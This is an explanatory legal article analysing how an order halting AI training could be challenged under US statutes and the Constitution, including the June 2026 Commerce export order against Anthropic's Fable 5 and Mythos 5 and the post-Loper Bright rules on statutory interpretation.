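# US constitutional and administrative-law challenges to an order halting AI training

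## What is an order halting AI training, and on what grounds could it be challenged?

A halt order is a binding federal command to stop, or not to start, training AI models of a stated kind. No such order is publicly known as of December 2026, but in September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department writes safety rules, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). The companies bound by a halt order would probably sue, and people who depend on those companies might too. A federal court would have to decide whether the issuer had the power to give the order and whether the Constitution allows such an order. The answers would depend largely on whether the order came from the executive branch acting under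 old statutes, an agency acting under a new one, or Congress itself.

### What a halt would stop

The models at issue are programs that learn from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. What they learn is stored in their weights, which Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* defines as the numerical parameters a model learns in training. The weights and the architecture, which is the plan of calculations that uses them, make up the whole working model. Training is the computation that sets the weights. The developer runs data through the model, measures the error in its outputs, adjusts the weights slightly and repeats, often for weeks or months on thousands of chips. Inference is running the finished model, which computes a reply to a user's prompt without changing the weights.

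Because the weights stay fixed, a developer cannot patch a model the way a software company patches a program. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) notes that the AI company Anthropic has to train a new model to replace a deployed version of its model, Claude. A training halt would therefore leave existing models running but prevent developers from training their successors. It could also cover fine-tuning, a further round of training that developers often use to adjust a finished model, so the order's text has to specify whether it does.

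Laws usually separate large training runs from small ones with a compute threshold, a cutoff based on the amount or cost of computation. The common unit is the floating point operation, a single step of arithmetic. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, give two examples. The European Union's AI Act attaches duties to certain models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and the US AI Diffusion Framework, an export rule, set its threshold at 10²⁶. The Trump administration rescinded the US rule in May 2025.

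A computation threshold lets a company work out before training whether a planned run will cross it. But computation is only an "imperfect proxy for risk", as *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) puts it, because some large models pose little danger, some small ones pose a lot, and better algorithms keep lowering the computation needed for a given ability. Computation has also become harder to count. Regulators have usually added up pre-training, the long first stage, and the post-training that follows. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* notes that pre-training once made up 90–99% of the total, but developers now get much of their progress from techniques that the rules often leave out, such as generating synthetic data. Epoch AI also projects that a fixed threshold will catch more and more models. A developer challenging a halt would cite these problems to argue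 that the threshold has little to do with the danger.

Halting training is different from cutting off a model that people already use. The government did the latter in June 2026, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to law professor Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), the company could not reliably sort its users by nationality and shut both models off for everyone within hours. Customers would find it harder to prove injury from a training halt than from that shutdown, because the product they would lose does not exist yet.

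The legal basis also differs. Export law regulates transfers, and much of the argument over the June order concerned whether sending a prompt and getting a reply amounts to a "release" of the model's technology. A training run inside an American data center sends nothing to any user, so a statute that covers access to a released model may not cover training. Officials who withdraw a model can cite something a tester got it to do, but officials who stop a training run have to rely on a forecast of the model's future capabilities. Compliance is also harder to check, since confirming that a data center has stopped training takes reports or inspections, while anyone can see whether a public model still answers.

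### Three forms of halt

An *executive halt* comes from the President or an agency under existing statutes. Suppose the Commerce Department orders the largest AI developers by letter to stop all training above 10²⁷ operations for six months. It cites export-control and emergency-powers statutes that Congress passed for other purposes, and Congress takes no action.

A *delegated halt* rests on a new statute written to authorize such orders. Suppose Congress creates an agency for advanced AI and authorizes it to suspend training when it finds a grave risk to public safety. A year later, the agency makes that finding and orders the same six-month halt.

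In a *statutory halt*, Congress makes the decision itself. For example, it could pass a law banning anyone in the United States from training a model with more than 10²⁷ operations, with fines and prison for violations. The ban would apply without an official having to make any findings first.

Real proposals can combine these forms. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, Congress itself would permanently ban superintelligence, and the new department would run a system of approvals.

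### Congress, the President, agencies and courts

According to the American Constitution Society (2025), Congress makes laws, the President carries them out, and courts decide whether either has acted lawfully. A statute binds everyone it covers until Congress repeals it or a court refuses to enforce it. Congress can legislate only under a power listed in the Constitution, and for AI training the obvious candidate is its power over interstate commerce.

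An executive order is a written directive from the President, and no statute gives Presidents a general power to issue one. *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021) explains that an order has legal force only if it rests on the President's constitutional powers or on power that Congress has delegated. A later President can generally revoke it, so a halt by executive order might last no longer than the administration that issued it.

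Agencies such as the Commerce Department have only the powers that statutes give them, and the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 (APA) governs how they use those powers. The federal government's overview, ACUS's *Administrative Procedure Act*, describes two ways agencies act. In rulemaking, an agency sets policy for the future. It normally publishes a proposal, takes public comments, and publishes the final rule at least 30 days before it takes effect. In adjudication, an agency decides a particular matter, such as a license application, and the result is an "order" in the APA's narrower sense. Most adjudication is informal, and the APA prescribes almost no procedure for it.

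Commerce could therefore try to impose the hypothetical six-month stop through a regulation or through letters to individual companies. A regulation covering every developer would look like a rule and would need notice and comment unless an exception applied, such as the one for military and foreign affairs. Letters would be much faster, but each company could object that it never got a chance to respond.

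The APA also lets people harmed by an agency's action ask a court to set it aside. Its definition of "agency" excludes Congress, so a halt imposed by statute is not open to APA review. The Supreme Court has held that the President's own acts are not directly reviewable under the APA either. In practice, challengers sue the officials who carry out the President's directive, so if the President ordered Commerce to halt training, a developer would sue Commerce.

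### "No power to do this" and "the Constitution forbids this"

A plaintiff can argue either that the agency lacks the power it claims or that the Constitution forbids the order no matter who issues it. Section 706 of the APA lists these grounds separately, requiring courts to set aside agency action "in excess of statutory jurisdiction" and action "contrary to constitutional right" (U.S. Government Publishing Office, *Scope of review*, 2011).

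The Supreme Court's tariff ruling of February 20, 2026 is an example of a successful "no power" challenge. Troutman Pepper Locke's *Supreme Court Strikes Down IEEPA Tariffs* reports that the Court held that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a statute for emergencies with a foreign source, does not authorize the President to impose tariffs. The ruling did not make tariffs unconstitutional, and the President responded with a new surcharge under a different statute. A developer that beat an executive halt on this ground might likewise only delay a halt, because Congress could grant the missing power the next month. A ruling that the First Amendment protects training would be much harder to get around, since it would apply to Congress too. Some other constitutional defects are easier to repair, since an agency that gave no hearing can hold one and Congress can tighten a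 statute that delegated too loosely.

One suit can raise both kinds of challenge. In February and March 2026 the President told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, barred military contractors from doing any business with the company and designated it a supply chain risk. In August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on each of Anthropic's claims. The government conceded that no statute supported the contractor ban. The court rejected the designation because the statute concerns covert sabotage by an adversary, and Anthropic had only argued openly over contract terms. It also found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had denied it due process by giving it no notice or chance to respond. But Anthropic lost on its separate claim that the President had acted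 without any authority. The court noted that exceeding a statute is not in itself a constitutional violation, and that Anthropic had not sufficiently shown that the President lacked constitutional authority of his own.

The different grounds also led to different remedies. Anthropic needed its constitutional claims to stop agencies from following the President's directive, because setting aside the Secretary's actions under the APA would not have done so. The ruling concerned a government customer cutting off a supplier, which is quite different from a training halt.

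### Who could sue

A plaintiff in federal court needs standing, meaning a concrete injury that the challenged act caused and that a ruling could repair. A developer ordered to stop a training run has the clearest case for standing, but it may not want to fight a government it also sells to and depends on. Legion, an Anthropic customer that makes software for lawyers, sued after the June 2026 order. It called the loss of Fable 5 "immediate, irreparable and existential", while Anthropic said it was grateful to the administration for working to resolve the matter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5 ban* (2026) reported that Legion claimed a contractual right to use the model. Few customers could claim such a right to a model that has not yet been trained.

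Chip makers and data center operators could cite canceled orders as an injury. Investors would have more trouble, because courts generally leave it to a company to sue over its own injuries. States might also try to sue. Lawfare, a legal publication, suggested that some states may have standing in a dispute over licenses to sell AI chips to China, depending on their tax laws.

### Which challenges fit which halt

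*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a legal study of limits on developing and releasing AI, groups the litigation risks under free speech, administrative law and the Fourteenth Amendment. The Fourteenth Amendment binds the states, so due process claims against a federal halt would come under the Fifth Amendment, which also requires the government to pay for property it takes.

Challengers could make several administrative-law arguments. The simplest is that no statute authorizes the halt. If the statute is ambiguous, courts no longer have to accept the agency's reasonable reading of it, because the Supreme Court overruled that rule, known as Chevron deference, in *Loper Bright* (2024). Under the major questions doctrine, an agency also needs clear authorization from Congress for decisions of vast economic and political significance. The nondelegation doctrine limits how much lawmaking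 power Congress may hand to others, even when it does so clearly.

In the table, "yes" means that a plaintiff can raise the challenge, whatever its chances.

| Challenge | Executive halt (Commerce, existing law) | Delegated halt (new agency, new statute) | Statutory halt (Congress sets the line) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No statutory authority | Yes | Yes, if the order goes beyond the new statute | No, but Congress needs a power listed in the Constitution |
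| Agency misread an unclear statute (*Loper Bright*) | Yes | Yes, where the new statute is unclear | Only if an agency interprets the ban when enforcing it |
| Major questions doctrine | Yes | Yes, if the grant of power is vague | No |
| Nondelegation doctrine | Yes, if a court reads the old statute broadly enough to allow a halt | Yes | No, unless the statute lets an agency move the line |
| Arbitrary decision or missing procedure (APA) | Yes against an agency, no against the President | Yes against an agency, no against the President | No |
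| Due process: notice and hearing | Yes | Yes | Rarely for a general law, though a company can object that the text is too vague to follow |
| Taking of property without compensation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Free speech, including prior restraint (a ban on speech before it occurs) | Yes | Yes | Yes |

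## Do existing statutes let the executive branch halt training?

Congress has never passed a statute for halting AI training, so if the Commerce Department ordered a six-month halt by letter, it would have to rely on a law written for another purpose. The main candidates are IEEPA, the emergency statute behind most US sanctions; the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA); the Defense Production Act of 1950 (DPA); and section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a legal memo that surveys these and several weaker candidates, concludes that existing law cannot support a full licensing system for advanced AI. That doesn't settle whether existing law could support a six-month halt, which would require less statutory authority than a permanent licensing system.

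### IEEPA and the missing foreign party

The President can use IEEPA only after declaring a national emergency over a threat that originates "in whole or in substantial part outside the United States". The President may then "investigate, regulate, or prohibit" transactions that involve a foreign country or national. Declaring the emergency is the easier requirement to meet. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* reports that IEEPA was the sole or main basis for 65 of the 71 emergencies that Presidents had declared under the National Emergencies Act of 1976. One of those, declared in 2015, concerned malicious cyber activity from abroad.

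The foreign party that IEEPA requires is harder to find when a US developer trains its own model. In January 2024 Commerce proposed a rule under the statute that would have made American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers and report any deal that could let a foreign entity train an advanced model useful for malicious cyber activity. The foreign customer met the requirement in those deals. A developer training its own model on chips in the United States has no such customer, and no foreign national need be a party to any step.

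IEEPA could more easily reach the foreign transactions that support a training run. The President might forbid a developer to take new money from a foreign fund or to buy chips made abroad. Such orders would make large runs more expensive and delay some of them, but a company with its chips already installed could keep training.

Congress has also exempted some dealings from IEEPA. The Berman Amendment, 50 U.S.C. 1702(b)(3), stops the President from using the statute to restrict imports or exports of information and "informational materials", such as books, films and news feeds. A separate exemption covers personal communications. In 2020 two federal judges relied on the Berman Amendment when they blocked Commerce's restrictions on the video app TikTok.

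Whether model weights count as informational materials is unsettled. A developer would argue that a file of numbers learned mostly from text is information in the ordinary sense. The government would answer that nobody reads weights, which serve only as instructions for a computer. The exemption matters less for training than for release because it protects imports and exports, and a domestic training run is neither. It would matter if the President tried to discourage training by restricting foreign sales of the finished model. The memo describes one such scheme, in which American developers would have to pass safety evaluations before selling AI subscriptions abroad.

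### Export controls

ECRA authorizes Commerce to control the export, reexport and in-country transfer of items with both civilian and military uses. A reexport goes from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer takes place within a single foreign country, so the term doesn't cover a handover between two companies in the United States. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) carries out the statute through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The regulations' main tool is a list of more than 3,000 items that exporters need a license to send to some or all countries. Other controls depend on who will receive an item or what they will do with it.

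BIS can also require a company to get a license for a stated activity by sending it an "is informed" letter. The letter takes effect at once, with no public comment. In August 2022 BIS used one to stop Nvidia from selling certain chips to China and Russia without a license. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, Commerce sends such letters fairly regularly to makers of chips and chipmaking equipment. The letters usually name specific customers, and a public rule often follows.

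The controls described so far apply only if something leaves the country or reaches a foreigner, and a training run in Texas does neither. Two parts of the regulations come closer to covering it. The deemed-export rule treats showing or giving controlled technology to a foreigner on US soil as an export to that person's home country. 15 C.F.R. 744.6 regulates what Americans do, whether or not any item crosses a border. It requires a license before a US person "supports" certain activities, including the development of weapons of mass destruction and the military intelligence work of certain countries. Support includes any contract, service or employment that the person knows may assist those activities.

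An American lab that trained a model for Chinese military intelligence would need a license under the second rule. A lab training a general-purpose model for the public would not need one unless "know" were read to cover the chance that some future user would misuse it, a reading that would extend the rule to much of the software industry.

### The June 2026 order to Anthropic

Commerce tested the reach of these regulations on June 12, 2026, when Anthropic received a letter from Secretary Howard Lutnick about its two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required Anthropic to get a license before any export, reexport or in-country transfer of the models to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States.

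The letter cited two provisions. The first, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), is part of ECRA and authorizes interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. The second, 15 C.F.R. 744.22(b), is part of the EAR and lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will go to a military-intelligence use or user in certain countries, including China and Russia. According to a Reuters account cited in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'* (Kim, 2026), the letter's stated concern was that military intelligence officials in such countries could exploit the models.

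Anthropic turned both models off for everyone because it could not reliably tell which users were foreign. Blocking users by location would not have been enough, since the order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States.

The two sides gave different accounts of what prompted the order. Rozenshtein relays the government's version from David Sacks, the former White House AI czar. In that version, a "highly credible trusted partner", reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated a jailbreak of Fable, a way around its safeguards. The administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Sacks said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable. Amazon was a major investor in Anthropic and supplied it with computing power.

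Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak. By the company's account, the jailbreak essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The demonstration Anthropic reviewed had found a few minor, known vulnerabilities, which the company said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. It added that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments" by the leading developers.

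In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risk and "wasn't based on a phone call." S&P Global (2026) reported that he said such assessments came from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), Commerce's AI testing office. He would not confirm or deny a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House.

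Two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress also questioned the procedure in a June 18 letter to Lutnick, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), from Rep. Sam Liccardo's office. They asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process that they read section 4817 to require before it treats something as an emerging technology. Kessler said at the July hearing that no interagency review had taken place and none was required. He said the departments of State, Defense and Energy review export license applications but don't have to sign off on an "is informed" letter.

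Kessler's answer fits the EAR provision, 744.22(b), better than the ECRA one, section 4817. Under 744.22(b), Commerce could skip the interagency process, but the order would need a link to military intelligence in the listed countries. A license requirement for a Canadian is hard to justify on that basis, and Mayer Brown calls the order's worldwide scope "without precedent". The scope would be easier to defend under section 4817, but Commerce would then have to answer the lawmakers' question about process.

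Commerce lifted the controls after 18 days, before settling any of this. A second letter, on June 26, let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 and exempted their foreign employees and Anthropic's own from the license requirement. Fable 5 remained subject to it. The letter cited "significant progress" and Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on protocols and standards, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On June 30, a third letter ended the requirement for both models, including for deemed exports, as Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reported.

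### Could export rules keep foreign staff off a training run?

The episode showed that Commerce can take a finished model off the market within hours, without a hearing, and that the developer will probably comply first and argue later. The legal theory went untested, including the disputed claim that letting someone use a model "releases" its technology. Commerce also did not limit training, although Anthropic's foreign employees temporarily lost the use of its best existing models.

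The part of the order that covered employees matters most for training. Ordinary users send prompts and get replies, but the engineers who run a training job may handle the weights, architecture and source code directly. Rozenshtein calls the weights the cleanest fit for export control, and Harvard Law Review concludes that giving a person access to them is probably a release of technology. Commerce could therefore send a developer a letter requiring a license before any foreign person handles the weights or training code of a model above some threshold, and then leave the license applications unanswered.

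Such a letter would have its own weaknesses. The regulations define controlled technology as information "required" to develop, produce or use some other item, and the June 12 letter never identified that item. A list entry for model weights would have helped, but it disappeared with the AI Diffusion Framework. If Commerce relied on section 744.22 again, engineers from most countries would have a good argument that it doesn't apply to them. The regulations also generally exclude published software, so anyone could still use code that a developer had already made public.

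Even a valid letter would not halt training, because US citizens and permanent residents could finish the run. The delay would depend on how many of the developer's key engineers were neither citizens nor permanent residents. Rozenshtein points out that such a control could lock out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

### The Defense Production Act

The DPA is in force as of December 5, 2026, but most of it will expire on December 11 unless Congress renews it. Congress has recently extended it only for months at a time. A defense bill in December 2025 moved the expiry date from January 30 to September 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). Section 2004 of a stopgap spending law, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), then moved it to December 11. The President signed that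 law in early September, as GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reported. A halt order that relied on the expiring parts could lose its legal basis within a week unless Congress extended them again.

Title I of the Defense Production Act contains the statute's strongest powers. The President can require companies to accept and prioritize any contract needed for the national defense, and can "allocate materials, services, and facilities" to promote it. The statute defines national defense broadly, and official guidance on Title I extends to terrorism, cyberattacks, pandemics and catastrophic disasters. But the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains that the President must find that the material in question is scarce, critical and essential to the national defense, and that the government can't meet its defense needs without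 seriously disrupting the civilian market.

Under the priorities power, the Pentagon could place a rated order for a large amount of computing time, which the data center would have to fill before serving other customers. That could displace a training run, but only to the extent that the government actually needed and paid for the capacity. Under the allocations power, the government could reserve scarce AI chips for companies that met its safety conditions, or order other companies to work on something besides frontier models. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* raises both possibilities and calls them "unprecedentedly aggressive". No administration has used the allocations power since the Cold War. The government used the priorities power during the COVID-19 pandemic to increase production of masks, ventilators and vaccine supplies.

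Title VII lets the government collect information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in 2025, appears to have relied on this power to make developers report on large training runs and safety tests. Officials could use such reports to identify whom to stop, but the power to collect information doesn't authorize them to halt a training run.

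Congress may soon narrow Title I. The DPA Modernization Act, which a House committee approved 41–0 in April 2026, would extend the statute to 2031 but limit the priorities power to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. Under the bill, a President would have to declare an emergency before using Title I on AI.

### Section 606(c) of the Communications Act

Section 606(c) is the only one of these provisions that expressly lets the President close equipment down. The President must first proclaim a war or national emergency and find the action necessary for national security or defense. The power then covers any "station for radio communication" and any device that can emit electromagnetic radiation between 10 kilohertz and 100 gigahertz and is "suitable for use as a navigational aid beyond five miles". The President may suspend the rules for such equipment,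 close it or take it over. Congress added the language on devices in 1951, when it feared that enemy bombers would navigate by American radio signals.

AI chips run at frequencies inside that range and emit a little radiation as they work, but a server meets only half of the definition because a pilot could not use a rack of servers inside a building to navigate. Section 606(d) covers wire communication, which might include a data center's network links. But it applies only during war or the threat of war, and a training run inside one building could continue with the outside lines cut.

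### Asking instead of ordering

The administration has relied mostly on requests. On June 2, 2026, ten days before the Anthropic letter, the President issued Executive Order 14409, which directs agencies to set up a voluntary framework for advanced models. Under the framework, developers can give the government access to a model up to 30 days before public release and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" for early use. Mayer Brown reports that on June 26 another developer launched new models to a small group of partners at the government's request. Conner (2026) writes in *The Many Open Questions* that the framework was still not public in mid-October, and calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system.

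A month before the executive order, Ball and Frazier (2026) argued in *Kicking the Tires* that the President lacked the power to force developers into government testing. They also argued that he didn't need that power, because the leading developers already shared models with CAISI and none wanted to be the company that skipped a test before a disaster.

A request is also much harder to challenge in court. An official needs no special statute to ask a company for something, so a challenger may be unable to argue that the official exceeded their authority. If the company agrees, it has nothing to sue over. If a customer loses access and sues, the government can say that the company made its own choice. The request may not count as reviewable agency action, since it imposes no legal duty. *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (Heath, 2026) criticizes the June executive order on these grounds,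 describing it as an attempt to avoid ordinary rulemaking and accountability to the courts.

The protection weakens if the request comes with a threat. Kessler told the House committee that BIS has "tools at our disposal" to restrict the spread of a model whose developer ignores the executive order's path, and that companies now know this. A developer could quote that remark to argue that it was coerced and that the request was in effect an order. But it would have to sue the agency that might send it the next letter, and show that the threat was aimed at its own decision.

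The framework covers the release of models, not their training, but the government could ask for a training pause in the same way. Competitors who agreed among themselves to stop training would risk an antitrust suit. Section 708 of the DPA gives companies a defense against antitrust claims for actions they take under a voluntary agreement that the President has approved. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* mentions agreements to pause or to set a pace for larger training runs. Section 708 is one of the few parts of the DPA that never expire. But an agreement would bind only the developers who joined, and the one most eager to keep training would have the least reason to join.

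Federal contracts give the executive branch firmer leverage. Under a procurement statute, the President can set terms for government purchases if the terms have a reasonably close connection to economy and efficiency in buying. The government could write limits on training into its AI contracts, and according to the memo, courts would likely uphold contract terms that promote safe AI development. A term that stopped all large training runs would be harder to connect to efficient purchasing. Developers could also avoid it by giving up government contracts.

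### How each statute would fare in court

A general halt under section 606(c) would almost certainly fail. The government's best argument is that Congress used the broad words "any device" and that modern servers emit radiation in the listed range. That reading would require a court to ignore the phrase about navigational aids, and would let the President shut down nearly every computer in the country by proclaiming an emergency. *Existing Authorities* says the words could arguably cover data centers but rates this use as unlikely.

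IEEPA would probably fail too. The statute covers property in which a foreign national holds an interest, and the government could argue that this includes a developer with shares owned by an overseas fund or chips subject to a foreign lender's claim. The developer could reply that a small foreign stake doesn't turn everything a company does into a foreign transaction. Treasury's sanctions practice supports that reply, since it generally treats a company as blocked only when blocked persons own at least half of it. The Supreme Court's refusal in the tariff case to find a power that IEEPA does not name also weakens the government's argument. The government would have a much stronger case under IEEPA against a foreign company that rents American chips to train its model.

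Whether ECRA authorizes an order depends on what the order covers. A flat ban on domestic training would very likely fall outside the statute, because ECRA requires a license for an export and a developer that plans none has nothing to apply for. Commerce could respond that a dangerous model will leak or be stolen once it exists, so stopping its creation is the only sure way to stop its export. A license requirement for foreign staff who handle model weights has a fair chance of being upheld, especially if Commerce limits it to nationals of the countries listed in 744.22 and explains the risk. The June order was far broader, so it is a poor guide to how a requirement like that would fare in court.

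The DPA comes closest to authorizing a halt, though the government would still more likely lose than win. Its wording is broad, and federal regulations on allocations allow an order to require a company to stop producing an item or to switch facilities from one purpose to another. *Existing Authorities* also rejects the common objection that the DPA covers production and not restriction, calling it legally dubious, but the paper was defending a reporting requirement, which is a much lighter burden than a halt. Ball and Frazier, by contrast, see no clear basis in the DPA even for compulsory testing of models. An allocation normally takes something scarce from one user so that a defense user can have it. A court might well accept that a training run had to wait if the government diverted the chips to defense work that needed them, but an order that merely left the chips idle for six months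 would not allocate them to anyone.

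## Who decides what an unclear statute means since Loper Bright?

The government's case for a halt under existing law depends on how broadly courts read a few words, such as "allocate" in the Defense Production Act and "export" in ECRA. Courts now decide for themselves what such words mean, whereas before Loper Bright they often had to accept an agency's reasonable reading. This will make it harder for an agency to justify a halt under a statute that Congress wrote for another purpose.

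### From Chevron to Loper Bright

The old rule came from *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984), a dispute over air pollution. The Clean Air Act regulated each "stationary source" of pollution, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) let states treat the equipment in a plant as a single source, as if a bubble covered it. The Supreme Court reviewed the EPA's reading in two steps. A court first asked whether Congress had directly addressed the precise question, and if so, it applied Congress's answer. If the statute was "silent or ambiguous", the court had to accept any permissible reading by the agency, even one the judges would not have chosen. The EPA won, although it had changed its interpretation over the years.

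The Supreme Court's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* ended Chevron deference in June 2024. Federal law let regulators require fishing boats to carry observers and made three groups of vessels pay for them. The Atlantic herring boats that sued were in none of these groups, but the fisheries agency made them pay anyway, at up to $710 a day. An appeals court found the statute unclear and upheld the agency's rule at Chevron's second step. Six justices held that this method violated section 706 of the APA, which tells the reviewing court to "decide all relevant questions of law". In their view, every statute has a best meaning, however hard it is to find, and as for any other reading, "if it is not the best, it is not permissible." They sent the case back without deciding who should pay for the observers.

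The government argued that agencies know their subjects better than judges do. The Court answered that judges can handle technical statutes with help from the parties, including the agency. It also said deference is least appropriate when the unclear words set the limits of the agency's own power. A suit over a halt order would usually be about those limits.

An agency's view still counts if it is persuasive. Under *Skidmore v. Swift & Co.* (1944), which *Loper Bright* left in place, its weight depends on how thorough, well reasoned and consistent it is. A reading is especially useful to a court if the agency adopted it when the statute was new and has held it ever since. If an agency first claimed during an AI crisis that a decades-old statute let it halt training, its reading would lack that history.

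Congress can also leave the choice to the agency, and courts must respect that. *Loper Bright* gave several examples. One labor law exempts some workers who care for the elderly, "as such terms are defined and delimited by regulations of the Secretary". A nuclear safety law requires companies to report defects that might be seriously dangerous, and has the Nuclear Regulatory Commission define by regulation how serious the danger must be. Other statutes let an agency "fill up the details" or limit it only by a flexible word such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". Under such statutes, the court checks that the agency stayed within its limits and gave sensible reasons. Sohoni points out in *Chevron's Legacy* that none of the Court's examples uses a set formula, although ambiguity alone no longer counts as a delegation. If judges treat many loosely worded statutes as delegations, agencies will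 get back much of the freedom they had under *Chevron*.

Even an express delegation has limits. Congress told the US Sentencing Commission to describe the "extraordinary and compelling reasons" that can justify releasing a prisoner early, and the Commission included certain changes in sentencing law that Congress had not made retroactive. The Supreme Court rejected that reading in 2026. According to the Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Lenity After Loper Bright*, Justice Barrett cited *Loper Bright* to explain that the Commission can give a statute meaning only within boundaries that Congress set and courts identify.

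Lawyers disagree about how much has changed. Justice Kagan warned in her *Loper Bright* dissent that the majority had taken control of every open question of regulatory law, however much expertise the question requires. Desai, in *Loper Bright as Jurisprudence*, expects only a small practical effect, because judges can often reach the same result by finding a delegation or by being persuaded by the agency's reading. Lucero (2026), in *Courts Back Agencies Despite Loper Bright Ruling, DOJ Says*, reported a similar point from the Justice Department, which said in January 2026 that appeals courts had mostly upheld agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes since the decision. The department isn't a neutral source, because it defends those readings in court. Its tally also included tax disputes, which are a weak guide to how a court would treat a new claim of power to stop an industry's main research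 activity.

### Facts and forecasts

*Loper Bright* left in place judicial deference to agencies on facts and policy. Under Section 706, courts must set aside an agency's choices if they are arbitrary. That test is much easier for the agency to meet than a requirement to persuade a judge that it is right.

The Supreme Court restated this strongly in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), a case about the environmental study for a proposed railway in Utah. The Court held 8–0 that the appeals court had not given the Surface Transportation Board the "substantial judicial deference" required in such cases, according to SCOTUSblog's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado*. Courts should not "micromanage" the many factual and policy choices an agency makes in such a study if those choices fall within "a broad zone of reasonableness", according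 to the ruling as quoted in Farella Braun + Martel's *Reason Rules in Seven County SCOTUS Decision*. The Federalist Society's *Supreme Court Unanimous Ruling in Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* suggests that the ruling is consistent with *Loper Bright*, with courts deciding what statutes mean and agencies taking the lead on technical and policy judgments.

A delegated halt could involve both kinds of question, as well as an express delegation. Suppose a new statute lets an agency suspend training that poses "a grave risk to public safety". The court would decide without deferring to the agency whether "public safety" includes mass unemployment, because that is a question of law. If the statute instead said "public safety, as defined by the agency", the agency could choose among the meanings the phrase allows. The agency would be making a forecast if it found that a run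 of 10²⁷ operations was likely to produce a model that can break into power grids. The court would uphold a reasonable, well-explained forecast even if the judges would have made a different one.

*Seven County* may not help a halting agency as much as its language suggests. It concerned the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires agencies to study environmental effects but doesn't dictate what they decide. Glicksman (2025), in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, notes how suddenly sweeping deference became a "bedrock principle" for a Court that had been cutting back agency power. He also points out that the Court has always read the Act narrowly. A developer could add that deference in *Seven County* let a private project go ahead, whereas a halt would stop one. But the Court had already told judges in *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC* (1983), a case on nuclear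 waste storage, to be at their most deferential when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science.

### Is a query a "release"?

For foreigners inside the United States, the June 2026 order to Anthropic relied on the deemed-export rule, which applies only to a "release" of technology or source code. Commerce therefore needed to show that letting a foreigner type a prompt and read the reply counts as a "release" of the model's technology.

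The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.15 Release* defines a release as happening when a foreign person's "visual or other inspection" of an item reveals technology or source code, or when someone shares either with a foreign person in speech or writing. A Fable user never sees the model's weights, architecture or source code.

According to Harvard Law Review, Commerce would likely respond by pointing to distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and uses the answers to train another model. Anthropic has warned that foreign labs, including DeepSeek in China, have extracted its models' capabilities this way. Commerce could argue that enough answers reveal what the model has learned, so anyone who can query the model can inspect its technology. The words "other inspection" give this argument some support because they aren't limited to looking at an object.

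Commerce's own explanation of the definition is a serious obstacle. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote in *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016) that an inspection must "actually reveal" technology or source code. "Theoretical or potential access" is not a release. The State Department took the same position that year in its arms export rules, according to Steptoe's *Inside DDTC's New Definitions of Export, Re-export, Retransfer*. An ordinary user who asks Fable for help with a spreadsheet could in theory be distilling the model, but that is only potential access. The bureau also explained in the 2016 rule that the export regulations do not control services as such, with two narrow exceptions. A developer that runs a model on its own servers and sends back answers looks much more like a seller of services than an exporter of the model.

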